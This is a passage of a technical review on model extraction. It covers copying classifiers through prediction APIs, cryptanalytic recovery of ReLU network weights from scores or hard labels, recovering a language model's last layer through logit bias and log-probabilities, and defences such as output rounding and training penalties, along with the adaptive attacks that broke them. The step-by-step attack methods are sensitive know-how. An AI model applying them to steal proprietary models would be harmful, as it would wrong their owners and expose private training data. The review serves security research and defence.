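# Defences against model extraction and leaked-representation attacks on neural networks

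## What can an attacker see, and what can be learned from it?

Model extraction means using access to a machine-learning model to reproduce its behaviour or recover its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Most commercial models run on their owner's servers. Customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), which accepts an input and returns an output but does not reveal the weights. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that hiding the weights does not always prevent copying. They trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts as stand-ins for a victim's, attacked them through the ordinary query interface, and obtained copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

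Related attacks use the vectors that a network computes on the way to its output. Companies store these vectors in databases, and organisations that train a model together send them to one another. An attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text or image behind a vector, or work out private labels. Owners can alter or withhold outputs, watch for suspicious queries, mark a model so that they can recognise a copy, or add noise to the vectors or encrypt them. Which of these defences helps depends on what the attacker can see.

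### From input to answer

Take a photograph of a BMW and a small classifier that knows three classes: car, garbage truck and carrot. (The trio comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.) The image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the list by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new vector. These intermediate vectors are hidden states. One of the last can serve as an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the whole image, so that similar images get nearby vectors. The final layer turns it into one raw score per class, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

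$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 9 for car, 4 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. The probabilities are then about 0.99326, 0.00669 and 0.00005. The service may return all three probabilities, or only the word "car", which is a hard label.

A language model works the same way, but with many more classes. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each with a vector, and transforms these vectors through many layers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the last step as $\mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$, where $g(p)$ is the final hidden state for the prompt $p$ and the matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models they cite, the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The system picks the next token from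 the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Users normally see only the text. Some models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the provider decides whether to show it. In 2024 some APIs also returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen logits, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the full list of logits.

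Providers also sell models whose only output is an embedding, one vector for a whole passage. Search systems store millions of these vectors in a database and find the ones nearest to a query. An attacker who copies the database gets the vectors but not necessarily the texts.

Gradients appear only in training. The trainer compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient for a given value in the network is how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. At each logit, the gradient is the probability the network gave to that class minus the probability it should have given, a result Hinton and colleagues derive for a more general case. For the BMW, with the correct label "car", the three gradients are about −0.00674, 0.00669 and 0.00005. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so anyone who sees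 these numbers can identify the label.

Outsiders ordinarily can't see a network's hidden states or gradients. In split learning, however, two parties each hold part of one network. The first sends hidden states forward across the cut, and the second sends gradients back. One use is vertical federated learning, in which, say, a retailer and a bank hold different facts about the same customers, and only the bank has the labels, which record who defaulted on a loan. The labels are harder to infer from the gradients if the cut lies below the logits, because the gradients have then passed through further layers before crossing it.

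### One answer at three levels of detail

The BMW photograph shows that what an attacker can learn depends on the form of the model's answer. An attacker who sees the full probabilities can recover every difference between logits, because $\ln(p_{\text{car}}/p_{\text{truck}}) = 9 - 4 = 5$, and the same calculation works for truck and carrot. The only unknown is a constant added to all three logits, which has no effect on the output.

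If the service rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00. The gap between the car and truck logits could then be anywhere from about 4.2 to 5.3. Truck still ranks above carrot, but the attacker no longer knows by how much, because the probability of carrot might be 0.004 or one in a billion. If the service returns only a hard label, the attacker learns only that car has the largest logit. A blurred picture with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would have produced the same label. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while three probabilities rounded to two decimals carry fewer than 14.

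The small probabilities help an attacker copy a model because they show how it generalises. Hinton and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A second model can learn from that ratio. They used the name distillation for training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Developers use distillation to shrink their own models, and doing the same to someone else's model without permission is model extraction. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. In every paper that compared probabilities with labels, the probabilities produced better copies.

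The gap between returning probabilities and returning only hard labels can be wider still for an attacker who wants the weights. A logistic regression, a simple two-class model, with $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknown parameters. Each probability it returns gives one linear equation in them, so $d+1$ random queries are enough to solve for the whole model, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. Without probabilities, the attacker has to search for the boundary between classes. For the multiclass regressions and neural networks in their tests, this took up to 100 times more queries, though the copies still matched the originals on over 99% of the input space. Hard labels therefore slow this attacker down, but whether the delay is enough depends on the price of a query.

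### Access and aims

A threat model specifies what an attacker can obtain and what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access to a classifier's output: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all scores, and all logits. An attacker may also have access to generated text, stolen embeddings or the vectors exchanged in split learning. A dash in the table means that the access gives no direct way to achieve the goal. For instance, an attacker who sends queries already knows the inputs, so there is no need to reconstruct them.

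| Access | Copy behaviour | Recover weights | Reconstruct inputs | Infer private labels | Infer training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Train a copy on the labels | Linear models; much harder for networks | – | – | Membership inference |
| Scores (probabilities or logits) | Train a copy, usually a better one | Small networks; last layer of a language model | – | – | Membership inference; typical features of a class |
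| Generated text | Train a student on the answers | Last layer, if users can also bias the logits | Another party's hidden prompt | – | Passages that the model memorised |
| Embeddings from a stolen database | Train an imitation, if the source texts are known | – | Embedding inversion | – | Membership inference, with queries to the embedding model |
| Vectors exchanged in split learning | Train a stand-in for the other party's layers | – | Inversion of hidden states | Label inference from gradients or hidden states | Reconstructed inputs are themselves training data |

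Embedding inversion means reconstructing all or part of an input from its embedding. Label inference means working out another party's private labels from exchanged vectors, gradients or a trained part of the network. Membership inference means working out whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. If that data came from a clinic for one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

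Queries alone cannot determine the exact weights of a network built from the common ReLU neuron, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Jagielski and colleagues note that one can multiply everything going into such a neuron by a positive constant and divide everything coming out by the same constant without changing the network's behaviour. Since the two networks respond identically, no number of queries can distinguish them. At most, an attacker can use queries to obtain a functionally equivalent network, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

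Attackers also differ in the data and knowledge they start with. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by the data the attacker holds: data from the same distribution as the original training set, other data from the same problem domain, unrelated data, or no real data at all. They also recorded whether the attacker knew the target's architecture. Few of the papers stated a threat model, so the reviewers had to infer most of them from the experiments, and only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable with one another. A success rate is of little use for judging the risk to a particular service unless the attacker's data and knowledge are also reported.

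### How to measure an attack

The two main scores for a copied classifier are accuracy and fidelity, both measured on $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy $\hat f$ gives the correct label ($\hat f(x_i) = y_i$). Fidelity is the share on which the copy agrees with the original $f$ ($\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)$), whether or not the original is right. If the original is right on 90% of the inputs, a copy that never errs has a fidelity of only 90%, because it doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service will care about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to one who wants to use the copy to prepare an attack on the original, for example by finding emails that will get past a spam filter.

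A copy's accuracy should also be compared with what the attacker could have achieved without stealing. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image model that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their best copy reached 64.5% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. The same training method reached 62.5% with ImageNet's public labels, so access to the proprietary model added two percentage points.

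Two language models rarely produce identical free text, so fidelity has to be measured by similarity. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used BERTScore, which compares two texts through the vectors a language model assigns to their words. They ran six extraction attacks with 1,000 queries each against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of the attacks produced students with almost the same average accuracy on six tasks (61.10% and 61.05%) but very different fidelity scores (0.337 and 0.073). The second attack trained its student only on the parsed answers, so the student could solve the problems but its text did not resemble the teacher's.

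The strictest measure for reconstructed text is exact-match recovery, the share of inputs that the attacker recovers word for word. It can understate the harm, since a reconstruction with one wrong preposition counts as a failure even if it contains the patient's name. For label inference, accuracy can overstate the harm. If 95% of customers repay their loans, an attacker who always guesses "repaid" is right 95% of the time without learning anything, so an attack has to be more accurate than that to show a leak.

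Averages mislead in membership inference as well. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for the users it exposes, while the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of real members that the attack identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly names as members). One simple attack they tested was 60% accurate on average but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Papers such as *LeakBoost* (2026) still follow this convention.

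The true-positive rate over a whole test set can hide a serious leak about one person. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training set and protects everyone else. Over a test set of 50,000 records, that leak barely changes the true-positive rate. They propose planting canaries, which are artificial records that resemble the most exposed real ones, and measuring the attack on those alone.

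Carlini, Paleka and colleagues count an attack's tokens, which determine the bill, separately from its queries, which determine how long it takes when the provider limits requests per hour. An attacker can often use fewer of one by using more of the other. The same researchers extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars. An attacker without suitable data usually pays more, and according to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, attacks that use artificial inputs against image classifiers typically need millions of queries.

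### How to measure a defence

The obvious way to test a defence is to measure how much it lowers the attacker's score. To isolate that effect, Liu and colleagues trained one student on a model's undefended answers and another on its defended answers to the same queries, using the same training procedure. This comparison suits defences meant to make the copy worse. Watermarks, which are meant to make a copy recognisable, and detectors of suspicious queries may succeed without making the copy any worse, so each needs its own measure.

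This must be weighed against the loss of utility for legitimate users. *MISLEADER* (2025) measures utility by the average similarity between the defended model's outputs and the original's, which can hide harm to individual users. *ADS-C* (2026) criticises earlier defences that alter probabilities for not guaranteeing that the top class stays the same on every query. A customer could therefore receive the wrong diagnosis from a scan even when average similarity is high. Apart from any loss of utility, a defence may slow answers, use more computation, or require retraining, for which the owner may no longer have the original data.

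A defence that scores well in tests may still be worthless if the attacker in those tests knew nothing about it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. The idea became established in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fully specified the defence, with the attacker limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the inventors of those defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

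In the BMW example, suppose the owner scrambles the small probabilities but always leaves "car" on top for the sake of honest users. The attacker can adapt by using only the top class as a hard label, which *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) treats as the least effective attack that any such defence can force. The attacker can also try to undo the scrambling. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes one method, which is to submit several slightly altered versions of the same input and average the answers, cancelling much of the disturbance. However, an attacker who knows how a defence works may still not know its secrets. The attackers in Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, had no access to watermark keys or detection thresholds.

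Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences against membership inference, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most exposed records. They found about ten times the leakage that standard tests had shown. They also compared the defences, at similar utility, with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is released, which training usually achieves by adding noise. Even with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, differentially private training protected the records better than any of the five defences.

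Adapting to a defence can also make the attacker's own model worse, and a fair test measures that loss. Liu and colleagues translated watermarked answers into French and back before training a student model on them. For one of the three watermarks they tested, this weakened the mark in the student, but the student's accuracy also fell from 58.05% to 48.62%, and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088.

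## Can a network's exact weights be recovered from its outputs?

An attacker can recover the weights of a small ReLU network from its outputs, apart from a rescaling that no query can detect. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the task as code-breaking. Like a block cipher, a ReLU network alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones, and its weights act as the secret key. An attacker who chooses the inputs and receives exact outputs can work out the weights one layer at a time.

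### Reading one neuron

An attacker can recover the weight $w$ and bias $b$ of a single neuron with one input, $f(x) = \max(0, wx + b)$, from its outputs. If $w = 2$ and $b = -3$, queries at 0, 1, 2 and 3 return 0, 0, 1 and 3. The output rises by 2 between the last two queries, so the attacker can infer that $w = 2$. Extending that line back to zero gives $x = 1.5$, the input at which the neuron switches on. There $wx + b = 0$, so $b = -3$. An input at which a neuron switches on or off is called a critical point.

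Inside a network, the attacker sees this neuron's output only after later weights have scaled it and it has been combined with the outputs of other neurons. Suppose the output near the critical point is $5 \cdot \max(0, 2x - 3)$ plus a contribution from other neurons that rises by 4 per unit. The total slope is then 4 to the left of 1.5 and 14 to the right. The other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so subtracting the left slope from the right leaves 10, which is the neuron's own weight, 2, multiplied by the weight on its output, 5. The attacker cannot tell how 10 splits into two factors but doesn't need to, because $\max(0, 10x - 15)$ is the same function as $5 \cdot \max(0, 2x - 3)$.

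With several inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each. A change of 10 along one input and −5 along another means the two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. These ratios, together with the matching bias, are the neuron's signature.

The measurements above don't determine the neuron's sign. They also fit $\max(0, -10x + 15)$, a neuron that is active to the left of 1.5 and inactive to the right. Its slope also rises by 10, from −10 to 0, and the other neurons would then contribute a slope of 14 instead of 4. For a lone neuron, the flat side shows which sign is correct, but in a network neither side need be flat. A copied neuron with the wrong sign is active on exactly the wrong inputs, so the attacker has to determine the sign before moving on.

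### From one neuron to a whole network

To find critical points, the attacker queries the network along a straight line through input space and compares the slopes of the output on neighbouring segments. If two slopes differ, a neuron has switched between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates the point. Once the attacker has the signature and sign of every neuron in the first layer, they can compute that layer's output for any query, treat it as the input to the second layer, and repeat the process. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations.

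Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't choose their inputs freely. Those inputs are the outputs of the previous ReLU layer, so they are never negative, and at any critical point some of them are zero. A weight has no effect when its input is zero, so each critical point reveals only part of a deep neuron's signature. The attacker has to collect many critical points, work out which belong to the same neuron, and merge the partial signatures.

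Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They recovered its 100,480 parameters with about three million queries in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about three parts in a hundred million. For layers beyond the first, however, they generally had to try all $2^n$ combinations of signs for a layer of $n$ neurons. The computing time therefore grew exponentially with the size of the network, although the number of queries grew only polynomially. Their largest example with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters.

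*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the search over signs. Starting from a critical point, the attacker moves the input slightly in a direction chosen to change the target neuron much more than the others, and then in the opposite direction. The target neuron's change reaches the output only on the side where the neuron is on, because the ReLU blocks it on the other. Other neurons add noise to the comparison between the two sides, so the attacker repeats it at about 200 points. The researchers tested the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas the older search would have had to try $2^{256}$ combinations in each layer.

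That experiment recovered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Navigating the Deep* that it assumed the signatures were already known, and that attackers had rarely recovered signatures beyond the third layer. They attributed this to the equations for a signature, which often lack enough independent information in deep layers, and to critical points from even deeper layers, which can be mistaken for points of the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they carried out the first complete polynomial-time extraction, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

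Parameter counts can make these results look more alike than they are. A network of eight layers with eight neurons each that takes CIFAR-10 images (3,072 input values) has about 25,000 parameters, but all except about 500 of them are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. The number of hidden layers and their width better indicate how hard a network is to extract.

### When the service returns only labels

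A service that returns only hard labels hides the slopes, because the answer stays "dog" until another class scores higher, even as neurons switch on and off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work on these attacks described hard labels as a defence for this reason, and presents the first way around it, at least in principle. The attack's computing time grows roughly as $n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}$ for $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this comes to about 17 million steps for four neurons and about $5 \times 10^{34}$ for ten.

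In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) reduced the time to polynomial by studying the shape of the boundary between classes. For a network that takes three numbers as input, the points at which "dog" and "car" tie for first place form a surface made of flat pieces, because the network is linear wherever no neuron switches. The attacker takes a "dog" input and a "car" input, repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on this surface, and then moves along the surface until it bends. At the bend, a neuron switches and two flat pieces meet in a straight line. If the neuron is in the first layer, this line lies in the plane on which the neuron is exactly at its switching point. Finding a second line in this plane with a different direction determines the plane, which gives the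 neuron's signature.

To find the sign, the attacker moves away from the bend along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This usually happens sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because its changes then reach the later layers. The attacker repeats this at a hundred to a thousand bends and takes the majority result.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues applied these steps to a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another eight and a half. This was a proof of concept that an outsider could not have repeated, because the program read gradients from inside the model instead of estimating them from labels. It also assumed, for each layer, that the preceding layers were perfectly known. The 16 hours excluded deciding which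 bends belong to the same neuron, which would have taken weeks with the method as it stood.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the attack does not always take a polynomial number of queries. It can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs at which the neuron switches on or off, and for some neurons the number of queries this takes grows exponentially with depth. The attack cannot recover a neuron that never switches, however many queries are made. In trained networks, they found some neurons that are almost always on and others that are almost always off. Missing the ones that stay off does no harm, because they contribute nothing to the output. But a neuron that stays on feeds every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the extraction from going further. Canales-Martínez and colleagues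 had looked for always-on neurons in their own trained networks and found none, so how much the problem matters depends on the network.

Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy called cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on behaves as a linear function and affects the switching points of neurons in the next layer. These points are easier to find, and the attacker uses them to recover the missing weights. The copy may be wrong on the rare inputs that would switch the neuron off.

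In 2026 several groups turned the proof of concept into attacks that use only labels. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) grouped bends by computing an approximate weight direction for each one and checking which directions were nearly parallel. This took about a minute for 2,000 bends, while the older method would have needed 847 hours. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, in under 13 hours with about two billion queries. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so bends caused by different neurons all carry information about the same weights.

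*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. An earlier demonstration by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used a network whose weights did not come from training. Ito and colleagues found a way to determine signs without further queries. A neuron's weights help to set the tilt of the class boundary only when the neuron is on, so the attacker can compare the two flat pieces at each bend and see on which side the tilt varies more with those weights. About 50 bends per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The networks extracted completely were smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of inputs.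 Those inputs were random numbers, so the result does not directly show how often a copy would give a real digit the same label as the original.

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (October 2026) combined partial extraction with ordinary training. They recovered as many weight directions as they could, held them fixed, and trained the rest of the copy on the original's labels. They also adapted the attack to Leaky ReLU, which lets negative values through at a reduced slope instead of blocking them. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, though the advantage did not hold for every layer and architecture. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the finished copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Even this level of agreement required gradients, hidden states and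 true weights that a customer of a real service would not have. Biswas and colleagues also warn that a copy can agree closely with the original without having its weights.

The table shows what each experiment recovered. In all of them the attacker knew the architecture.

| Experiment | Hidden layers of the target | Output used | What was recovered | Help from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
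| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 of 128 neurons | Raw numbers | All weights | None |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 | Raw numbers | Signs only | Signatures |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 8 of 8 | Raw numbers | Almost all weights | None |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | Labels | All weights, one layer at a time | Gradients and earlier layers |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 4 of 64 | Labels | Signatures of two layers and of 26 neurons in the third | None |
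| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Labels | Both convolutional layers | None |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 of 16 | Labels | All neurons except those that are almost always off | None |

No published attack has recovered all the weights of a modern image classifier or language model. The CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters classified only 52% of its test pictures correctly, while the best model at the time reached 99.5%. The attacks also generally assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs and that the network uses 64-bit precision. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would not allow the tiny steps that the attacker needs. Some other restrictions are weakening. Chen, Tang and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 on networks with other activation functions and on convolutional networks with average or max pooling, and *Extracting CNNs in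 the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker does not know the architecture.

### The last layer of a language model

Language models take tokens as input instead of real numbers, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount and measure a slope. They are also far larger than any network in the table. Their last layer is still exposed. For a prompt $p$, the logits are the product $W \cdot g(p)$ of the last weight matrix and the final hidden state. The hidden state has $h$ entries, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits for every prompt are a linear combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$.

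Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state with two entries:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two prompts with the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) produce the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5). A third prompt, with the hidden state (2, 2), produces the logits (2, 2, 4, 2), which equal 0.8 times the first list plus 0.4 times the second. The logits for any other prompt will also be a weighted sum of these two lists, so an attacker who sees only logits can conclude that the hidden state has two entries.

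For a real model, the attacker places $n$ lists of logits side by side in a matrix $Q = W H$, where the columns of $H$ are the unknown hidden states. The rank of $Q$, or number of independent columns, cannot exceed $h$, and it reaches $h$ once the attacker has tried enough different prompts. Rounding errors make every new list look slightly independent, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the lists extend in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

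The same data give $W$ up to a linear change of basis. In the example, the attacker can use the first two lists of logits as the columns of a new matrix $\tilde{W}$. Each column is $W$ times a hidden state, so $\tilde{W} = W G$, where

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

contains the two hidden states. The attacker does not know $G$ and cannot find it from logits, since $(WG)(G^{-1} g(p)) = W g(p)$ for every invertible $G$. A model with the last layer $WG$ and correspondingly transformed hidden states would give identical answers. For the smallest LLaMA model, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, $W$ has about 131 million entries, roughly 2% of the model's parameters. About 17 million numbers, the entries of $G$, remain undetermined.

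Without access to full lists of logits, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had to reconstruct them through OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and accepted biases of up to 100. As in the BMW example, subtracting one log-probability from another gives the difference between the two logits. The attacker picks a likely token $R$ as a reference and adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five. If $y$ stands for the returned log-probabilities, then for each of the four tokens

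$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each query yields four logits relative to the reference, and repeating this across the vocabulary yields the full list of logits. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five models available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
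| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it. An attacker does learn the model's width, which often indicates its total size.

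The researchers warned the affected providers before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The most direct remedy is to stop users from adding a bias to the logits, but customers use this control to restrict what a model may write. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that function and still prevent the attack. A provider can also refuse to combine a bias with log-probabilities in one query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive (about 120 dollars instead of 12 for babbage).

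Refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities does not stop the attack, because the bias alone is enough. The attacker can raise the bias on a token until it just overtakes the leading token, and the bias then equals the gap between their logits. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. A service that tightly limits both controls still leaks information. If it returns only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower a logit by exactly one, lowering the logit of a token with a probability of 1% raises the top token's probability by a factor of about 1.006. The attacker can calculate the token's original probability from that rise, but the result is less precise, with about 6 correct bits per logit instead of 23.

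The owner can also change the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 entries wide instead of 768 by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. The noise was too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions. Adding enough noise to the logits would stop the attack but could make the answers less useful.

### Defences for small networks

Rounding a model's outputs can hide the tiny differences that some extraction attacks measure, but it is only a partial defence. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities from simple regression models to two or three decimals, their equation-solving attack became less accurate but remained far better than an attack using labels alone. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested much finer rounding on ReLU networks,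 to multiples of $2^{-31}$, or about half a billionth. This completely defeated the 2020 attack and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. However, an attacker who knows about the rounding can measure slopes over wider intervals, where the differences are large enough to survive it, and Noman and colleagues recovered models this way. Coarser rounding pushes the attacker towards hard-label methods, which need far more queries and computing time.

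Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It changes the training of the network and leaves the service's outputs alone. To the usual loss they added a penalty for differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons in the same layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert^2$$

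Here $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights of the two neurons in a pair, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons with similar weights should switch at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their slopes and could not separate them. The defence needs no extra computation once the network is in use, and it changed accuracy by less than 1%. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

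A year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the defence had worked for a different reason. They examined about 1.6 million small probes around critical points in six protected MNIST networks. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no probe switched two first-layer neurons at once, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately. The old attack failed later, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios matched, and the threshold for 784 inputs was ten. Measurements from neurons trained to resemble each other easily passed this test, so the attack merged them into one group.

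Wu and colleagues changed only the sorting rule. Their rule tests whether a single scale factor makes two measurements match across all the weights they share, and then whether the biases match under the same factor. For example, measurements of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8) can come from one neuron, but (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) cannot, even though three of the four numbers agree. The new rule raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors below one in a million. Wu and colleagues did not extract the deeper layers, but Kurian and Aysu had recommended protecting only the first layer, reasoning that an attacker who cannot get past it cannot reach the others. Wu and colleagues knew of no other defence that researchers still believed effective against this kind of extraction.

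## How well can a model be copied by training on its answers?

An attacker can build a free substitute for a paid model without its weights by training a second network to give the same answers. This works even on models far too large for weight recovery, because the copy can differ from the original in architecture and size. The quality of the copy depends on which questions the attacker asks, how much each answer reveals, and what the second network could do before this training.

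### Training the copy

The attacker collects inputs, such as photographs or prompts, submits them to the victim model and trains the student on the resulting pairs of inputs and answers. The attacker then measures the student's accuracy and fidelity on other inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used 60% of each dataset to train the victim, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing. This split is convenient for research, but it gives the attacker the same kind of inputs the victim learned from, which an outsider may not have.

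Suppose the target gives a blurred picture probabilities of 0.40 for car, 0.35 for garbage truck and 0.25 for carrot, while the student gives 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The gradients at the logits (the student's probabilities minus the target's) are then 0.20, −0.25 and 0.05. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which lowers car and raises truck, bringing both closer to the target's probabilities. With only the hard label "car", the student would be trained towards probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the gradients would be −0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. Training would then raise car and lower truck, moving both further from the target's probabilities. Labels for many similar pictures would eventually correct this, but would require more queries.

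Language models usually return only text, so the attacker treats every token of an answer as a hard label. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the student learns to assign a higher probability to the token that came next. A 500-token answer therefore supplies 500 labels. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out that this is not distillation in the original sense. The original method trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which commercial APIs don't return. Lambert considers "synthetic data" a better name for what developers now do.

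### From small classifiers to chatbots

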